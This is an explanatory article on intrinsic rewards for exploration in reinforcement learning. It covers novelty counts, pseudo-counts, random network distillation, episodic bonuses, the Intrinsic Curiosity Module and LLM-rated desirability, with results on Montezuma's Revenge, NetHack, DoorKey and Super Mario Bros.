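# Intrinsic rewards for exploration: novelty, curiosity and desirability judged by a language model

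## Sparse task rewards and the idea of an intrinsic reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions in its environment bring the most reward. An intrinsic reward is an extra reward that the learning system computes itself and adds to the reward that defines the task, usually to make the agent explore. Researchers turned to intrinsic rewards because many tasks give reward so rarely that an agent acting at random may never receive any, which leaves it with nothing to learn from.

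DoorKey, a small test environment, illustrates the basic terms. On a grid of 8 by 8 squares, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green square. The state is the whole situation at a given moment, including where the agent stands, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open. The agent sees only the squares near it, so it acts on a partial observation of the state. At each step it takes an action, such as moving forward or picking something up. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions, and it learns by changing that rule. An episode is one attempt, from the starting position until the agent reaches the green square or runs out of steps. Quadros, Silva and Alves (2025), in *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning*, chose DoorKey as a test because it rewards the agent only for reaching the green square, not for picking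 up the key or opening the door. The reward is larger when the agent takes fewer steps.

As Barto (2012) explains in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, the agent tries to maximise its expected return, the sum of the rewards still to come, and most algorithms give later rewards less weight. They multiply a reward that lies k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.82 if it is 20 steps away and about 0.13 if it is 200 steps away. A task reward is sparse when it is zero, and so adds nothing to the sum, on almost every step.

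### Why random action fails

A sparse reward, such as 1 for solving the task and 0 for everything else, is easy to write down and matches what the designer wants. But its gradient is zero almost everywhere, as Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) point out in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*. Small changes to the policy make no difference to the return, so the learning algorithm gets no signal about how to adjust the policy.

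Suppose an agent moves through a corridor with 20 junctions and must go left or right at each one. The correct choice leads to the next junction, and the wrong one ends the episode and returns the agent to the start. The only reward is 1, at the far end. An agent that chooses at random makes all 20 choices correctly with probability (1/2)^20, which is once in 1,048,576 episodes on average. Every failed episode returns 0, so the agent learns no more from failing at the last junction than from failing at the first.

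Computing power is of limited help. Random episodes in this corridor last about two steps on average, so the first success takes about 2.1 million steps. Zheng and colleagues ran the dungeon game NetHack at roughly 32,000 steps per second on one graphics processor. At that speed, the first success would take about a minute. But each added junction doubles that time, so with 40 junctions the same machine would need a little over two years.

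The corridor is harsher than many real tasks, such as DoorKey, where several routes lead to the goal and a wrong turn only delays the agent. But in those tasks too, when success needs many particular choices in sequence, the chance of making them all by accident shrinks exponentially with their number.

### The combined reward

One way out is for the designer to write a denser reward by hand, with something for the key and something for the door. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, regard this as impractical for every task one might want an agent to solve, since each new task needs fresh work from someone who understands it. The alternative is a second reward that the learning system computes as it goes:

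r = r_task + β·r_intrinsic

Here r_task is the task reward, r_intrinsic is the intrinsic reward (or bonus), and β is the bonus weight, which the designer sets.

Before the first task success, r_task is zero on every step and the agent learns from the bonus alone. If the agent in the corridor earns a bonus for each junction it has seldom reached, it is rewarded for getting past the first junction and learns that choice, then the second, and so on. An idealised agent that retained each correct choice at once would reach the far end after about 20 failed episodes on average. Neural networks learn far more slowly, but they benefit for the same reason. The bonus lets the agent learn 20 choices one at a time, each with even odds, instead of having to guess all 20 correctly in one episode, which has about a one-in-a-million chance. The value of β matters little in this phase, at least in principle,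 because multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best.

After the first success, the task reward and the intrinsic reward compete. The agent's total return is the task return plus β times the intrinsic return, so β sets the exchange rate between them. If a detour through unfamiliar territory adds 5 units of intrinsic return and reduces task return by 0.3, the agent gains by taking it whenever β exceeds 0.06. A bonus for unfamiliar states shrinks as the agent revisits them, ideally until the task reward alone determines what the agent does, but a bonus for events that someone considers useful has no built-in decline.

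### Three questions behind a bonus

Designers have based intrinsic rewards on whether the agent has been in a state before, whether it could have predicted what just happened, and whether an event is worth reaching. A novelty bonus measures the first, usually with some count of earlier visits. A curiosity bonus measures the second, usually with the error of a predictive model or the model's improvement. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) similarly distinguishes methods that reward state novelty from methods that reward prediction error or uncertainty.

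Novelty, surprise and usefulness do not always coincide, even in a world as small as DoorKey. An empty corner that the agent has never entered is new, but it is easy to predict and of no use. A panel flickering at random on a familiar wall would never become predictable, and it would be useless too. By the hundredth episode the key is neither new nor surprising, but the agent still needs it to open the door.

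An agent can answer the first two questions from its own experience. It cannot answer the third that way before its first success, because rewards of zero give it no reason to value the key above the empty corner. That knowledge has to come from outside, for example from a person or a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of writing, including writing about keys, doors and how people use them. Quadros and colleagues tried this in DoorKey. After each action, they gave an LLM, LLaMA 3.2, the agent's mission and a list of the objects in view, and asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how far the new state helped. They added this rating and a novelty bonus to the task reward, each with its own weight. Their evidence for the combination is thin. They ran the novelty bonus alone and the combination three times each, the best single run used novelty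 alone, and one of the combined runs barely learned.

The argument for outside knowledge is stronger in large environments. Zheng and colleagues argue that novelty bonuses work well in smaller worlds but fail in those too big to explore fully in a reasonable time, since an agent that starts with no knowledge must rediscover structure that an LLM may already encode. They also acknowledge that novelty methods assume very little about the task and that some have theoretical guarantees. An LLM's rating has no comparable guarantee. It is a guess based on general training text, and it may be wrong for a particular environment.

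### Shaping rewards and intrinsic rewards

Papers on this subject use two overlapping terms for added rewards. A "shaping reward" is any reward added to the task reward to make learning easier. An "intrinsic reward", in its narrower sense, is an added reward that the learning system itself computes; Hou and colleagues describe it as generated by the agent. A fixed bonus of 0.1 that a programmer writes into the environment for picking up the key is therefore only a shaping reward, while a bonus that the agent computes for rarely visited squares is both.

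Zheng and colleagues use "intrinsic reward" in a broader sense that includes a designer's shaping terms, such as a hand-written measure of the distance to the goal. Barto doubts that there is a sharp boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. In his account, the "agent" of the theory is only the component that learns from reward, not the whole robot or animal, so every reward signal reaches it from outside, even one that depends on the robot's own memories. He proposes a continuum from clearly extrinsic to clearly intrinsic rewards. The label makes no difference to the learning algorithm, which receives one number per step and adjusts the policy to get more reward. It is more useful to ask what computes an added reward and from what information.

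### Where the idea came from

The term "intrinsic motivation" comes from psychology. Barto traces it to a 1950 study in which Harlow found that rhesus monkeys would work for hours at mechanical puzzles without any explicit reward.

Dayan and Sejnowski's *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control* cites Sutton's *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming* (1990) for the earlier use of exploration bonuses in reinforcement learning. Sutton's paper describes Dyna, a family of programs that learn a model of their environment and use it to plan. A companion summary, *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, gives the bonus as ε√n, where n is the number of time steps since the agent last tried a given action in a given state and ε is a constant. The bonus therefore favours actions that the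 agent has not tried for a long time or has never tried.

Sutton tested the exploration bonus in a maze where the only reward was at the goal. After 3,000 steps he opened a shortcut, and of the three programs he compared, only the one with the bonus found it. But the bonus also conflicted with the task, because it made the program keep retrying inferior actions. The program collected reward at a slightly lower rate before the shortcut opened, and Sutton noted that in a maze that never changed, it would eventually do worse than the same program without the bonus.

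Schmidhuber's *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) recounts the proposal in his *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991) to reward the agent whenever its model of the world predicts wrongly. As the model improves, the reward for a given situation fades and the agent moves on to others, an effect he called boredom. He also saw a flaw in this proposal, since an environment with real randomness would keep rewarding the agent for errors that no learning could remove. His revised version rewarded changes in the reliability of the model's predictions and added this reward to the external one, as in the combined formula with β = 1. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then handled both rewards.

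### Montezuma's Revenge and NetHack

Two games recur in the experiments on intrinsic reward. The first is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player climbs and jumps through rooms that *LESSON* (2023) describes as containing ladders, ropes, platforms, enemies and traps. The first level has 24 rooms. According to Burda and colleagues, rewards are hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play, and standard algorithms often fail to find a single positive reward in Atari games of this kind. Before their work, the best methods that used neither expert demonstrations nor access to the game's internal state had found about half the rooms.

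Burda and colleagues also ran the game with the task reward switched off, so that the agent learned only from a bonus for unfamiliar screens. It consistently found more than half the rooms. It also scored points, because fetching keys opens doors to rooms it has not yet seen. But its score did not stay high, because the agent had no incentive to go back for these objects once they had become familiar. A bonus can lead an agent to task rewards, but the agent needs the task reward itself to keep collecting them.

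NetHack, first released in 1987, is a much larger problem. The player descends through more than 50 dungeon levels to fetch the Amulet of Yendor, escapes with it, and crosses five final levels to offer it to a god. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) turned the game into a research platform with 93 possible actions. The game has over 450 items and 580 types of monster, many of which interact in ways that a newcomer would not guess. For example, greased armour keeps a kraken from grabbing and drowning the player, but a cursed can of grease coats the player's hands instead and makes them drop their weapon. Experts usually need tens of thousands of turns to win. *Dungeons and Data* (2022) counts NetHack among the hardest video games in history. According to *BALROG* (2024), agents that learn from scratch struggle with it partly because rewards are sparse,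 the game is long and random, and it is hard to tell which earlier action led to a later result.

Because winning was not yet feasible, Küttler and colleagues recommended measuring progress by the in-game score and added smaller tasks, such as finding the staircase to the next level. They acknowledged that the score is an imperfect measure, since human experts can win while keeping it low.

The games also differ in how often an agent meets the same situation twice. Go-Explore, the best method on Montezuma's Revenge in 2020, relied on the game always responding the same way to the same actions, which let it memorise a route back to a promising state and explore from there. NetHack procedurally generates new, partly random levels for every game, so an exact situation is very unlikely to recur. A bonus that counts each complete state separately would therefore reward nearly every state as new,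 and Küttler and colleagues concluded that NetHack requires new ways of judging when two states are alike. However, NetHack prints short text messages about much of what happens to the player. An LLM can read these messages, and the same message can appear in two dungeons with entirely different floor plans.

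## Bonuses for novelty

The simplest novelty bonus is a tally of visits. The agent keeps a count N(s) of how often it has been in each state s, and every visit earns an intrinsic reward of

β/√N(s)

The first visit to a state earns a bonus of β, the fourth earns β/2 and the hundredth earns β/10. After N visits, the bonus has shrunk in proportion to 1/√N. When an agent estimates an average from N noisy samples, its likely error shrinks at the same rate, so the bonus tracks how wrong the agent may still be about what happens in that state.

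### What theory guarantees in small worlds

Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, built this bonus into an algorithm called MBIE-EB and proved that it learns efficiently in any environment with a finite number of states and actions. The algorithm keeps a separate count n(s,a) for each pair of a state s and an action a. It also records the average reward R̂(s,a) and the frequency T̂(s′|s,a) with which the action has led to each next state s′. It then solves one equation per pair:

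Q(s,a) = R̂(s,a) + γ·Σ T̂(s′|s,a)·max Q(s′,a′) + β/√n(s,a)

The sum runs over the possible next states, and the maximum over the actions a′ available in each. Q(s,a) is an optimistic estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards, and the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. Because the bonus is part of the equation, a rarely tried action at the end of a corridor also raises the value of every step that leads towards it. The agent can therefore plan a route to unfamiliar states instead of having to find them by chance.

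The guarantee is what theorists call "probably approximately correct". The designer picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of steps on which the agent follows a policy more than ε worse than the best is at most a polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). These steps can occur at any time, since the agent may reach some region late and have to learn there too.

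Strehl and Littman's argument, which they make for the parent algorithm MBIE, relies on optimistic estimates, meaning that with high probability they are at least as high as the true values. The action that looks best is therefore either nearly best or likely to lead to a state-action pair that the agent has tried too seldom to judge. The agent can misjudge each pair only a limited number of times before its estimate for that pair becomes accurate, so the total number of mistakes is limited.

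This is a worst-case result, and the bound is too large to predict training time. For MBIE, it contains the factor 1/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶), which is 10¹⁵ for ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, even before accounting for the number of states. The theorem does show that the difficulty grows polynomially with the size of the world, whereas for the random agent in the corridor it doubled with every added junction.

### Counting when almost no image repeats

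The proof assumes that the agent can return to each state many times, which does not hold in a video game. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player can stand on the same spot twice with a moving skull in a different place each time, and the two screens count as different states. Nearly every screen therefore earns the full bonus, so the bonus does not guide the agent's exploration.

In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) replaced the tally with a density model, a program that learns from the images seen so far and assigns a probability to any image, including new ones. They then derived a count from these probabilities.

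Let ρ be the probability that the model assigns to an image, and ρ′ the probability it assigns to the same image after training on it once more. If the model were a plain tally, with N occurrences of the image among n observations, the two probabilities would be

ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1)

For a real density model nobody knows N or n, but ρ and ρ′ are easy to compute, and two equations are enough to find two unknowns. The first gives n = N/ρ. Putting this into the second gives N + 1 = ρ′(N/ρ + 1), which rearranges to N(ρ′ − ρ)/ρ = 1 − ρ′, and so

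N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

Bellemare and colleagues call this N the pseudo-count. It equals the true count in the case of an image that has occurred twice in 100 observations. There ρ = 2/100 and ρ′ = 3/101, so the numerator is (2/100)(98/101) = 196/10,100, the denominator is 98/10,100, and N = 2.

The formula becomes useful when the image is new. If the agent has seen similar images, the model may already give the new one a probability of 2/100 and raise that only to 3/101 after training on it. The pseudo-count is again 2, although the true count is zero. If the image is unlike anything the agent has seen, training on it once raises its probability by a large factor, and a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a pseudo-count of 0.01. The method requires that training on an image never lowers its probability, since the pseudo-count would otherwise be negative.

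Bellemare and colleagues tested pseudo-counts on the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken has to cross a busy road. They alternated between making the chicken wait for 250,000 frames and making it walk upwards for 250,000 frames, and tracked the pseudo-count for reaching the far side. It was almost zero at the first crossing, grew roughly in line with the real number of crossings, and stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position, where the chicken spent far more time. But the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the real counts, which were about 140,000 for the start and 1,285 for the far side, and the ratio between the two pseudo-counts was also wrong. They are still good enough to rank states by familiarity, which is most of what a bonus requires.

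The bonus was 0.05/√(N + 0.01), so a wholly new image earned 0.5 and an image with a pseudo-count of 100 earned 0.005. The square root matters because a bonus capped at β/N fades too fast and the agent explores too little. Bellemare and colleagues cite a 2009 proof by Kolter and Ng that no such bonus can carry a guarantee like Strehl and Littman's.

On Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with the pseudo-count bonus learned within 50 million frames to navigate 15 of the first level's 24 rooms, and one run reliably scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames. The gains on other games were smaller. Across 60 Atari games, a standard learning algorithm failed to clearly beat random play on 15 games without the bonus and on 10 with it.

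The density model in these experiments was crude. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) examined whether a better one would improve exploration, using PixelCNN, a neural network that was then among the best models of images. This created a difficulty, because the theory of pseudo-counts assumes that the model learns more and more slowly over time, just as each new count changes the proportions in a tally less.

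### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues saw a practical obstacle in counts and pseudo-counts, which are hard to compute when many copies of a game run in parallel. Their method, random network distillation (RND), needs no density model. Before training, the designer creates a neural network with random weights and freezes it. This target network, f, turns any screen into a list of numbers. The numbers have no meaning, but the same screen always produces the same ones. A second network, the predictor f̂, receives the same screen and learns to reproduce the target's output, training only on the screens that the agent visits. The bonus for a screen x is the predictor's error:

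r_intrinsic(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The predictor's error is small on familiar screens and large on screens unlike any it has trained on. Burda and colleagues checked this with images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, and varied how many examples of the other digit the mixture contained. The more examples it contained, the smaller the error on new images of that digit. A predictor that learned to copy the target on every possible input would make the bonus vanish everywhere. Such a predictor exists, since the target itself is one, but ordinary training did not produce it in this test.

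RND's bonus is a prediction error, but it behaves as a measure of novelty because of what it predicts. If an agent watches a coin toss, a model that predicts the next image has to guess heads or tails, and it will still be wrong half the time after a million tosses. RND's predictor instead receives the image of the landed coin and only has to reproduce the target's output for that image. After enough heads and tails, it gets both right and the bonus disappears. In general, a prediction can fail because similar examples were rare, because the answer is random, because the model lacks information or capacity, or because training has not found the best solution. RND removes the randomness, and it also removes the lack of information or capacity if the predictor has the target's architecture or a more capable one. Most of the error then comes from having seen too few similar examples. A screen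 that never showed the same picture twice could still keep the bonus high, because every picture would be new to the agent.

Burda and colleagues also changed how the agent adds up its rewards. This sum, the return, normally stops at "game over", so an agent that dies attempting a difficult jump loses any novelty it might have found later, and it may learn to avoid risk. A human player who fails the jump loses only the time needed to play back to that point. Burda and colleagues therefore let the intrinsic return continue across games. They kept the task return within a single game, because otherwise an agent could collect an easy early reward, end the game on purpose and repeat. The network estimates the two returns separately and adds them.

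The table gives the average final scores Burda and colleagues reported for six Atari games with sparse rewards. "No bonus" refers to the same underlying algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), without RND.

| Game | RND | No bonus | Best earlier method | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 3,700 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,813 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 2,209 | 3,351 |
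| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 15,806 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 12,380 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, RND scored more than twice as much as the best earlier method that used neither demonstrations nor the game's internal state, and it was the first such method to beat the average human. Comparing RND with the same algorithm without a bonus better isolates the bonus's effect. The comparison with earlier methods also reflects computing power, because most RND runs lasted 1.97 billion frames, almost 20 times the 100 million at which Bellemare and colleagues' best run had reached 6,600 points. Scores also varied widely between runs, and Burda and colleagues suspect that much depends on single choices, such as whether the agent leaves the first room to the left or right. On Solaris and Pitfall! the bonus made no useful difference.

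RND rarely passed the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, and only by accident. The level has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once. The last two doors both stand between the agent and the end of the level, so it must walk past two easier doors and save two keys for them. Opening an easy door brings an immediate reward, and novelty gives the agent too little incentive to wait. Burda and colleagues concluded that RND can handle local exploration, such as deciding whether to touch an object, but not plans that span a long stretch of play.

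### Novelty within an episode

In a procedurally generated world such as NetHack, a count over the agent's whole lifetime again works poorly. Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, tested this in grid mazes of ten rooms in a row, training each agent for 50 million frames on its bonus alone. When the maze was the same in every episode, agents with a count bonus or with RND reached the ninth room. When each episode had a new maze, the count agent reached only the fourth room and the RND agent the third. A new maze differs from the old ones in many details that do not matter, such as where the doors are, and a lifetime measure of novelty does not distinguish these differences from progress.

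The remedy is to ask what is new in the current episode. An episodic count N_ep(s) starts afresh each time, so the agent has a reason to move on through every new maze, however many mazes it has seen. RIDE combines this count with a measure of how much the agent's action changed the world:

r_intrinsic = ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √N_ep(s′)

Here s and s′ are the states before and after the action, and φ is a learned summary of a state. One network predicts the agent's action from φ(s) and φ(s′), and another predicts φ(s′) from φ(s) and the action. Training on these two tasks creates no pressure for φ to record things the agent cannot influence. Without the count in the denominator, the agent could keep earning a large bonus by opening and closing a door forever, since each action changes φ a lot. The count shrinks the bonus for repeat visits, so the fourth arrival in the same state earns half as much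 as the first.

In the changing mazes, the RIDE agent explored all ten rooms. Its rewards also differed more between actions. In a similar maze with seven rooms, Raileanu and Rocktäschel found that RIDE gave an average reward of 0.049 for opening a door, 0.018 for stepping forward and 0.007 for turning, while RND gave about 0.003 for each. But a large change to the world is not necessarily useful, and RIDE's formula cannot distinguish desirable changes from undesirable ones. They leave that problem to later work.

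Other methods keep the episodic idea and change what it multiplies. *BeBold* (2020) rewards the agent for crossing from well-known into little-known territory, using the difference between the inverse lifetime counts of two successive states. NovelD, a later version from the same group, replaces the inverse counts with a general novelty measure, in practice the RND error:

r_intrinsic = max[novelty(s′) − α·novelty(s), 0] if N_ep(s′) = 1, and 0 otherwise

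The constant α sets how much of the old state's novelty to subtract. With inverse counts and α = 1, a step from a state with 100 visits to one with 4 visits earns 1/4 − 1/100 = 0.24. The step back earns nothing because the difference is negative, and a step between two equally familiar states earns nothing because the difference is zero. The agent earns its reward at the edge of the region it knows, and only the first time it reaches a given state in each episode. *BeBold* reports solving 12 of the hardest tasks in MiniGrid, the family of grid worlds that Raileanu and Rocktäschel also used, and beating its baselines on NetHack.

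RIDE and NovelD both still need to recognise an exact state when it recurs within an episode. If the state includes a clock or a step counter, as the NetHack screen does, no state recurs, N_ep is always 1, and the episodic part of both formulas does nothing. E3B, which Henaff and colleagues published in 2022, replaces the count with a measure of how far a state lies from those already seen in the episode:

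r_intrinsic = φ(s)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(s), where C = Σ φ(sᵢ)φ(sᵢ)ᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the earlier states sᵢ of the episode, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant. As in RIDE, φ is a learned summary of the state that focuses on what the agent can affect, so a ticking clock should have little effect on it. The matrix C records which directions in the space of summaries the episode has already covered, and its inverse shrinks the bonus in those directions. If the agent has seen the same summary of length 1 n times, the bonus for another visit is 1/(n + λ). A summary of length 1 at right angles to all earlier ones gets 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, the bonus is about 0.24 after four visits and 10 for an entirely new direction. E3B therefore reduces to an episodic count when every state has its own direction, and otherwise gives partly novel states an intermediate bonus.

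Never Give Up, from Badia and colleagues at DeepMind in 2020, combines two timescales. The fast part is an episodic memory of state summaries φᵢ, which the agent empties at the start of each episode. It yields

r_episodic = 1/(√(Σ K(φ(s), φᵢ)) + c)

where the sum covers the nearest neighbours in the memory, K is close to 1 for near-identical summaries and close to 0 for unlike ones, and c is a small constant. The sum acts as a soft count of similar states. The slow part, m, is the RND error, rescaled so that an average error gives 1. The full bonus is

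r_intrinsic = r_episodic · min[max(m, 1), 5]

A state that the agent has not seen in any earlier episode can thus earn up to five times the episodic bonus. Once everything is familiar, the multiplier falls to 1, not 0, so the agent still earns a bonus for visiting different states within each episode. The name Never Give Up refers to this persistence. It also makes the weight of the bonus more important, and the method's successor, Agent57, adjusts that weight during training.

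### How a used-up bonus strands an agent

A lifetime novelty bonus can fade before the agent has found any task reward. Raileanu and Rocktäschel saw this in a harder maze of twelve rooms, where the count and RND bonuses fell to very low values early in training. The agents could no longer tell which actions led somewhere new and became trapped in parts of the maze. RIDE's bonus stayed higher even after 100 million frames, which keeps the agent moving but also means that the bonus keeps competing with the task reward.

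A fading bonus can also lead the agent to abandon an area before it has finished exploring it. Suppose two long corridors lead away from the start. The agent explores the first third of the left corridor and uses up the bonus there, then happens to turn right for many episodes and learns to prefer the right corridor. The rest of the left corridor is still unexplored, but the agent no longer earns a bonus on the squares leading to it, and its neural network may have lost the ability to get there. Ecoffet and colleagues, who introduced Go-Explore in 2019, call this detachment. They also point out that the random actions an agent uses to explore disturb it on the way to the frontier of what it has explored, so it may seldom get there.

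Go-Explore deals with both problems by keeping a list of the places it has reached. It shrinks each game screen to a low-resolution image and treats screens that shrink to the same image as one cell. For each cell it stores a way back, either a saved copy of the game or the sequence of actions that led there. It then repeatedly picks a cell, favoring those it has seldom picked, returns there without exploring on the way, and takes random actions from that point. Any new cell goes on the list, and a better route to a known cell replaces the old one. In the fork, the end of the explored stretch on the left stays on the list no matter how long the agent spends on the right.

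This loop produces a successful sequence of actions but not a policy that can cope with surprises, so a second phase trains a neural network to imitate the best sequences under random disturbances. The return step is the method's main weakness. Raileanu and Rocktäschel object that it assumes a world that either responds identically every time or can be reset to an earlier state, which is usually true of a simulator but not of a physical robot. Burda and colleagues made the game randomly repeat some of the agent's actions so that memorising a route would not work, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of methods that exploit a predictable game. A later version of Go-Explore trained a policy to return to earlier states, so it no longer needs to restore saved ones.

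### Novelty bonuses since 2024

Researchers still use the bonuses behind the well-known Montezuma's Revenge scores of 2016 to 2020, often as a standard tool. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) studied how agents lose old skills during further training, and used PPO with RND as its agent for Montezuma's Revenge. Quadros and colleagues used a novelty bonus as the baseline for the LLM's ratings in DoorKey.

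Some newer methods also use counts. In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) wanted a bonus for what the agent can still learn, minus a penalty for randomness that learning cannot reduce. They considered measuring the first part by the disagreement among several networks, but the networks converged and their disagreement shrank to about 10⁻⁷. The working version instead uses a count N, and the bonus is a constant times tanh²(1/√(N + 1)). This is 0.58 times the constant for an untried action and about 0.01 times the constant after 99 tries. The bonus shrinks like 1/N, which Kolter and Ng proved is too fast for the classical guarantee, but the agent has no task reward and Furutanpey and Dustdar do not claim that guarantee. Their formula also uses NovelD's rectified difference to withhold the penalty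 where unfamiliar states lie just ahead. They tested the method on two 10-by-10 grids and left detailed comparison with other methods to a later study.

In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated fruit fly with 20 different intrinsic rewards, including RND and Never Give Up, and no task reward. The arenas changed from episode to episode, and every method used the same body, network and amount of training. They then compared the simulated flies with recordings of real ones, looking at how they turned and whether their internal activity predicted a turn several seconds ahead. The closest match came from DIAYN, which rewards an agent for learning behaviours that an observer could tell apart. The comparison measured resemblance to real flies rather than success at a task, so it does not show that DIAYN would find a distant reward sooner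 than RND or Never Give Up.

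## Bonuses for curiosity

The simplest curiosity bonus is the size of a model's error when it predicts the next screen from the current screen and the agent's action. Unlike the predictor in random network distillation (RND), this model has to predict what an action will do, so its error depends on how the world works as well as on how often the agent has visited a place.

Error in predicting whole screens is a poor basis for a bonus. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, describe an agent that watches leaves move in a breeze. The position of each leaf in the next frame is very hard to predict, so the error stays high and the bonus keeps rewarding the agent for watching, even though the leaves have no effect on it.

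### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

The solution that Pathak and colleagues proposed, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), predicts a summary of the next screen instead of the screen itself. They wanted a summary that covers whatever the agent controls and whatever can affect it, such as a car with another driver, but omits things like the leaves. Three networks learn together from the agent's own experience:

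- An encoder φ turns a screen s into a list of 288 numbers, φ(s).
- An inverse model receives the summaries before and after a step, φ(s) and φ(s′), and guesses which action a the agent took.
- A forward model receives φ(s) and a and predicts the next summary. Its prediction is φ̂(s′).

The bonus is the forward model's error, scaled by a constant η:

r_intrinsic = (η/2)·‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

The inverse model trains the encoder to record what helps predict the agent's action. In DoorKey, the encoder has to record the position of a wall in the agent's view, because it helps predict whether the agent turned left or right. If a panel flickers on that wall, training gives the encoder no reason to record its colour, because the colour doesn't help with that prediction. The inverse model also prevents the encoder from mapping every screen to the same numbers. An encoder trained only for the forward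 model could do this, which would make prediction perfect and the bonus zero everywhere. Raileanu and Rocktäschel later used the same kind of encoder in RIDE.

### A maze and a platform game

Pathak and colleagues first tested ICM in a nine-room maze in VizDoom, a research version of the first-person shooter Doom. The agent earned a reward of 1 only for finding a vest, and an attempt ended after 2,100 steps. In the easy setting, the agent started in a random one of 17 places, some of them near the vest. In each of the two harder settings, it always started in the same room, which was 270 steps from the vest by the shortest route in one setting and 350 in the other.

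From 270 steps away, a standard learning algorithm called A3C scored 0% without a bonus and 100% with ICM. The two methods differed only in the bonus, so the comparison is fair. A rival bonus called VIME, which rewards information gain, averaged 46.1%, but that figure came from another team's experiments with a different learning algorithm, which scored 26.0% without a bonus. From 350 steps away, A3C again never succeeded without a bonus, while the ICM agent achieved a perfect score in 66% of runs. This is presumably two runs out of three, since Pathak and colleagues ran each method three times.

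They also tested whether the learned summary was necessary. A version that predicted raw pixels did about as well as ICM from 270 steps away, but it never found the vest from 350. When they replaced 40% of the image with white noise, ICM still scored perfectly from 270 steps away and the pixel version did much worse. They also gave agents random numbers as a bonus, and none of these agents reached the vest, so the benefit did not come simply from adding a variable reward to a task that had almost none.

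In the platform game Super Mario Bros., the agent learned from curiosity alone. It crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying early would have kept it in scenery it could already predict. It got stuck at a pit 38% of the way through the level. Clearing the pit takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses, and an agent that falls in never sees anything new on the far side. A curiosity bonus can break one distant goal into many nearer ones, but the agent still has to reach each one by chance the first time.

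An obstacle of this kind can also undo earlier learning. Pathak and colleagues moved the agent from the first level to the third, where it covered an average distance of 319 in the game's units without further training. After training on curiosity in that level, the average fell to 98. The agent could not get past a hard spot and could already predict most of what came before it, so the bonus was close to zero and the policy slowly degraded.

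### Curiosity as the only reward

Pathak then worked with three of the four researchers behind RND on *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), published two months before RND. They trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two robot simulations, a two-player version of Pong and two 3D mazes. They recorded the game scores but never gave them to the agents.

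They also hid the signal that an episode had ended, because it can reveal the task. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, a reward of 1 for every step survived is enough to produce a high score. Without the signal, dying only returns the agent to the start of the game. The curious agents still learned to avoid dying, because they had seen the start many times and could predict it well.

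With inverse-model features like ICM's, the curious agent scored higher than a random one in 75% of the Atari games. The share was about 71% in an appendix that compares the agents over most of the training period. In Breakout, each brick that disappears leaves a more complicated pattern, which makes the next bounces harder to predict, so a curious agent keeps breaking bricks and scores points as a by-product. In Super Mario Bros., an agent that trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels, far beyond the pit that had stopped the 2017 agent. The later agent also had a newer learning algorithm and much longer training, so the improvement does not come from a better bonus.

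Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity and score are so often aligned because designers make games that draw players onwards. If so, the result may not carry over to tasks that weren't designed for players. Even in games, the two are not always aligned. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curiosity failed to produce good play, and a curious agent sometimes scored below a random one. In Pong, the agent learned to keep the ball bouncing while its score levelled off. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies grew so long that the emulator stopped responding properly and began cycling through random colours.

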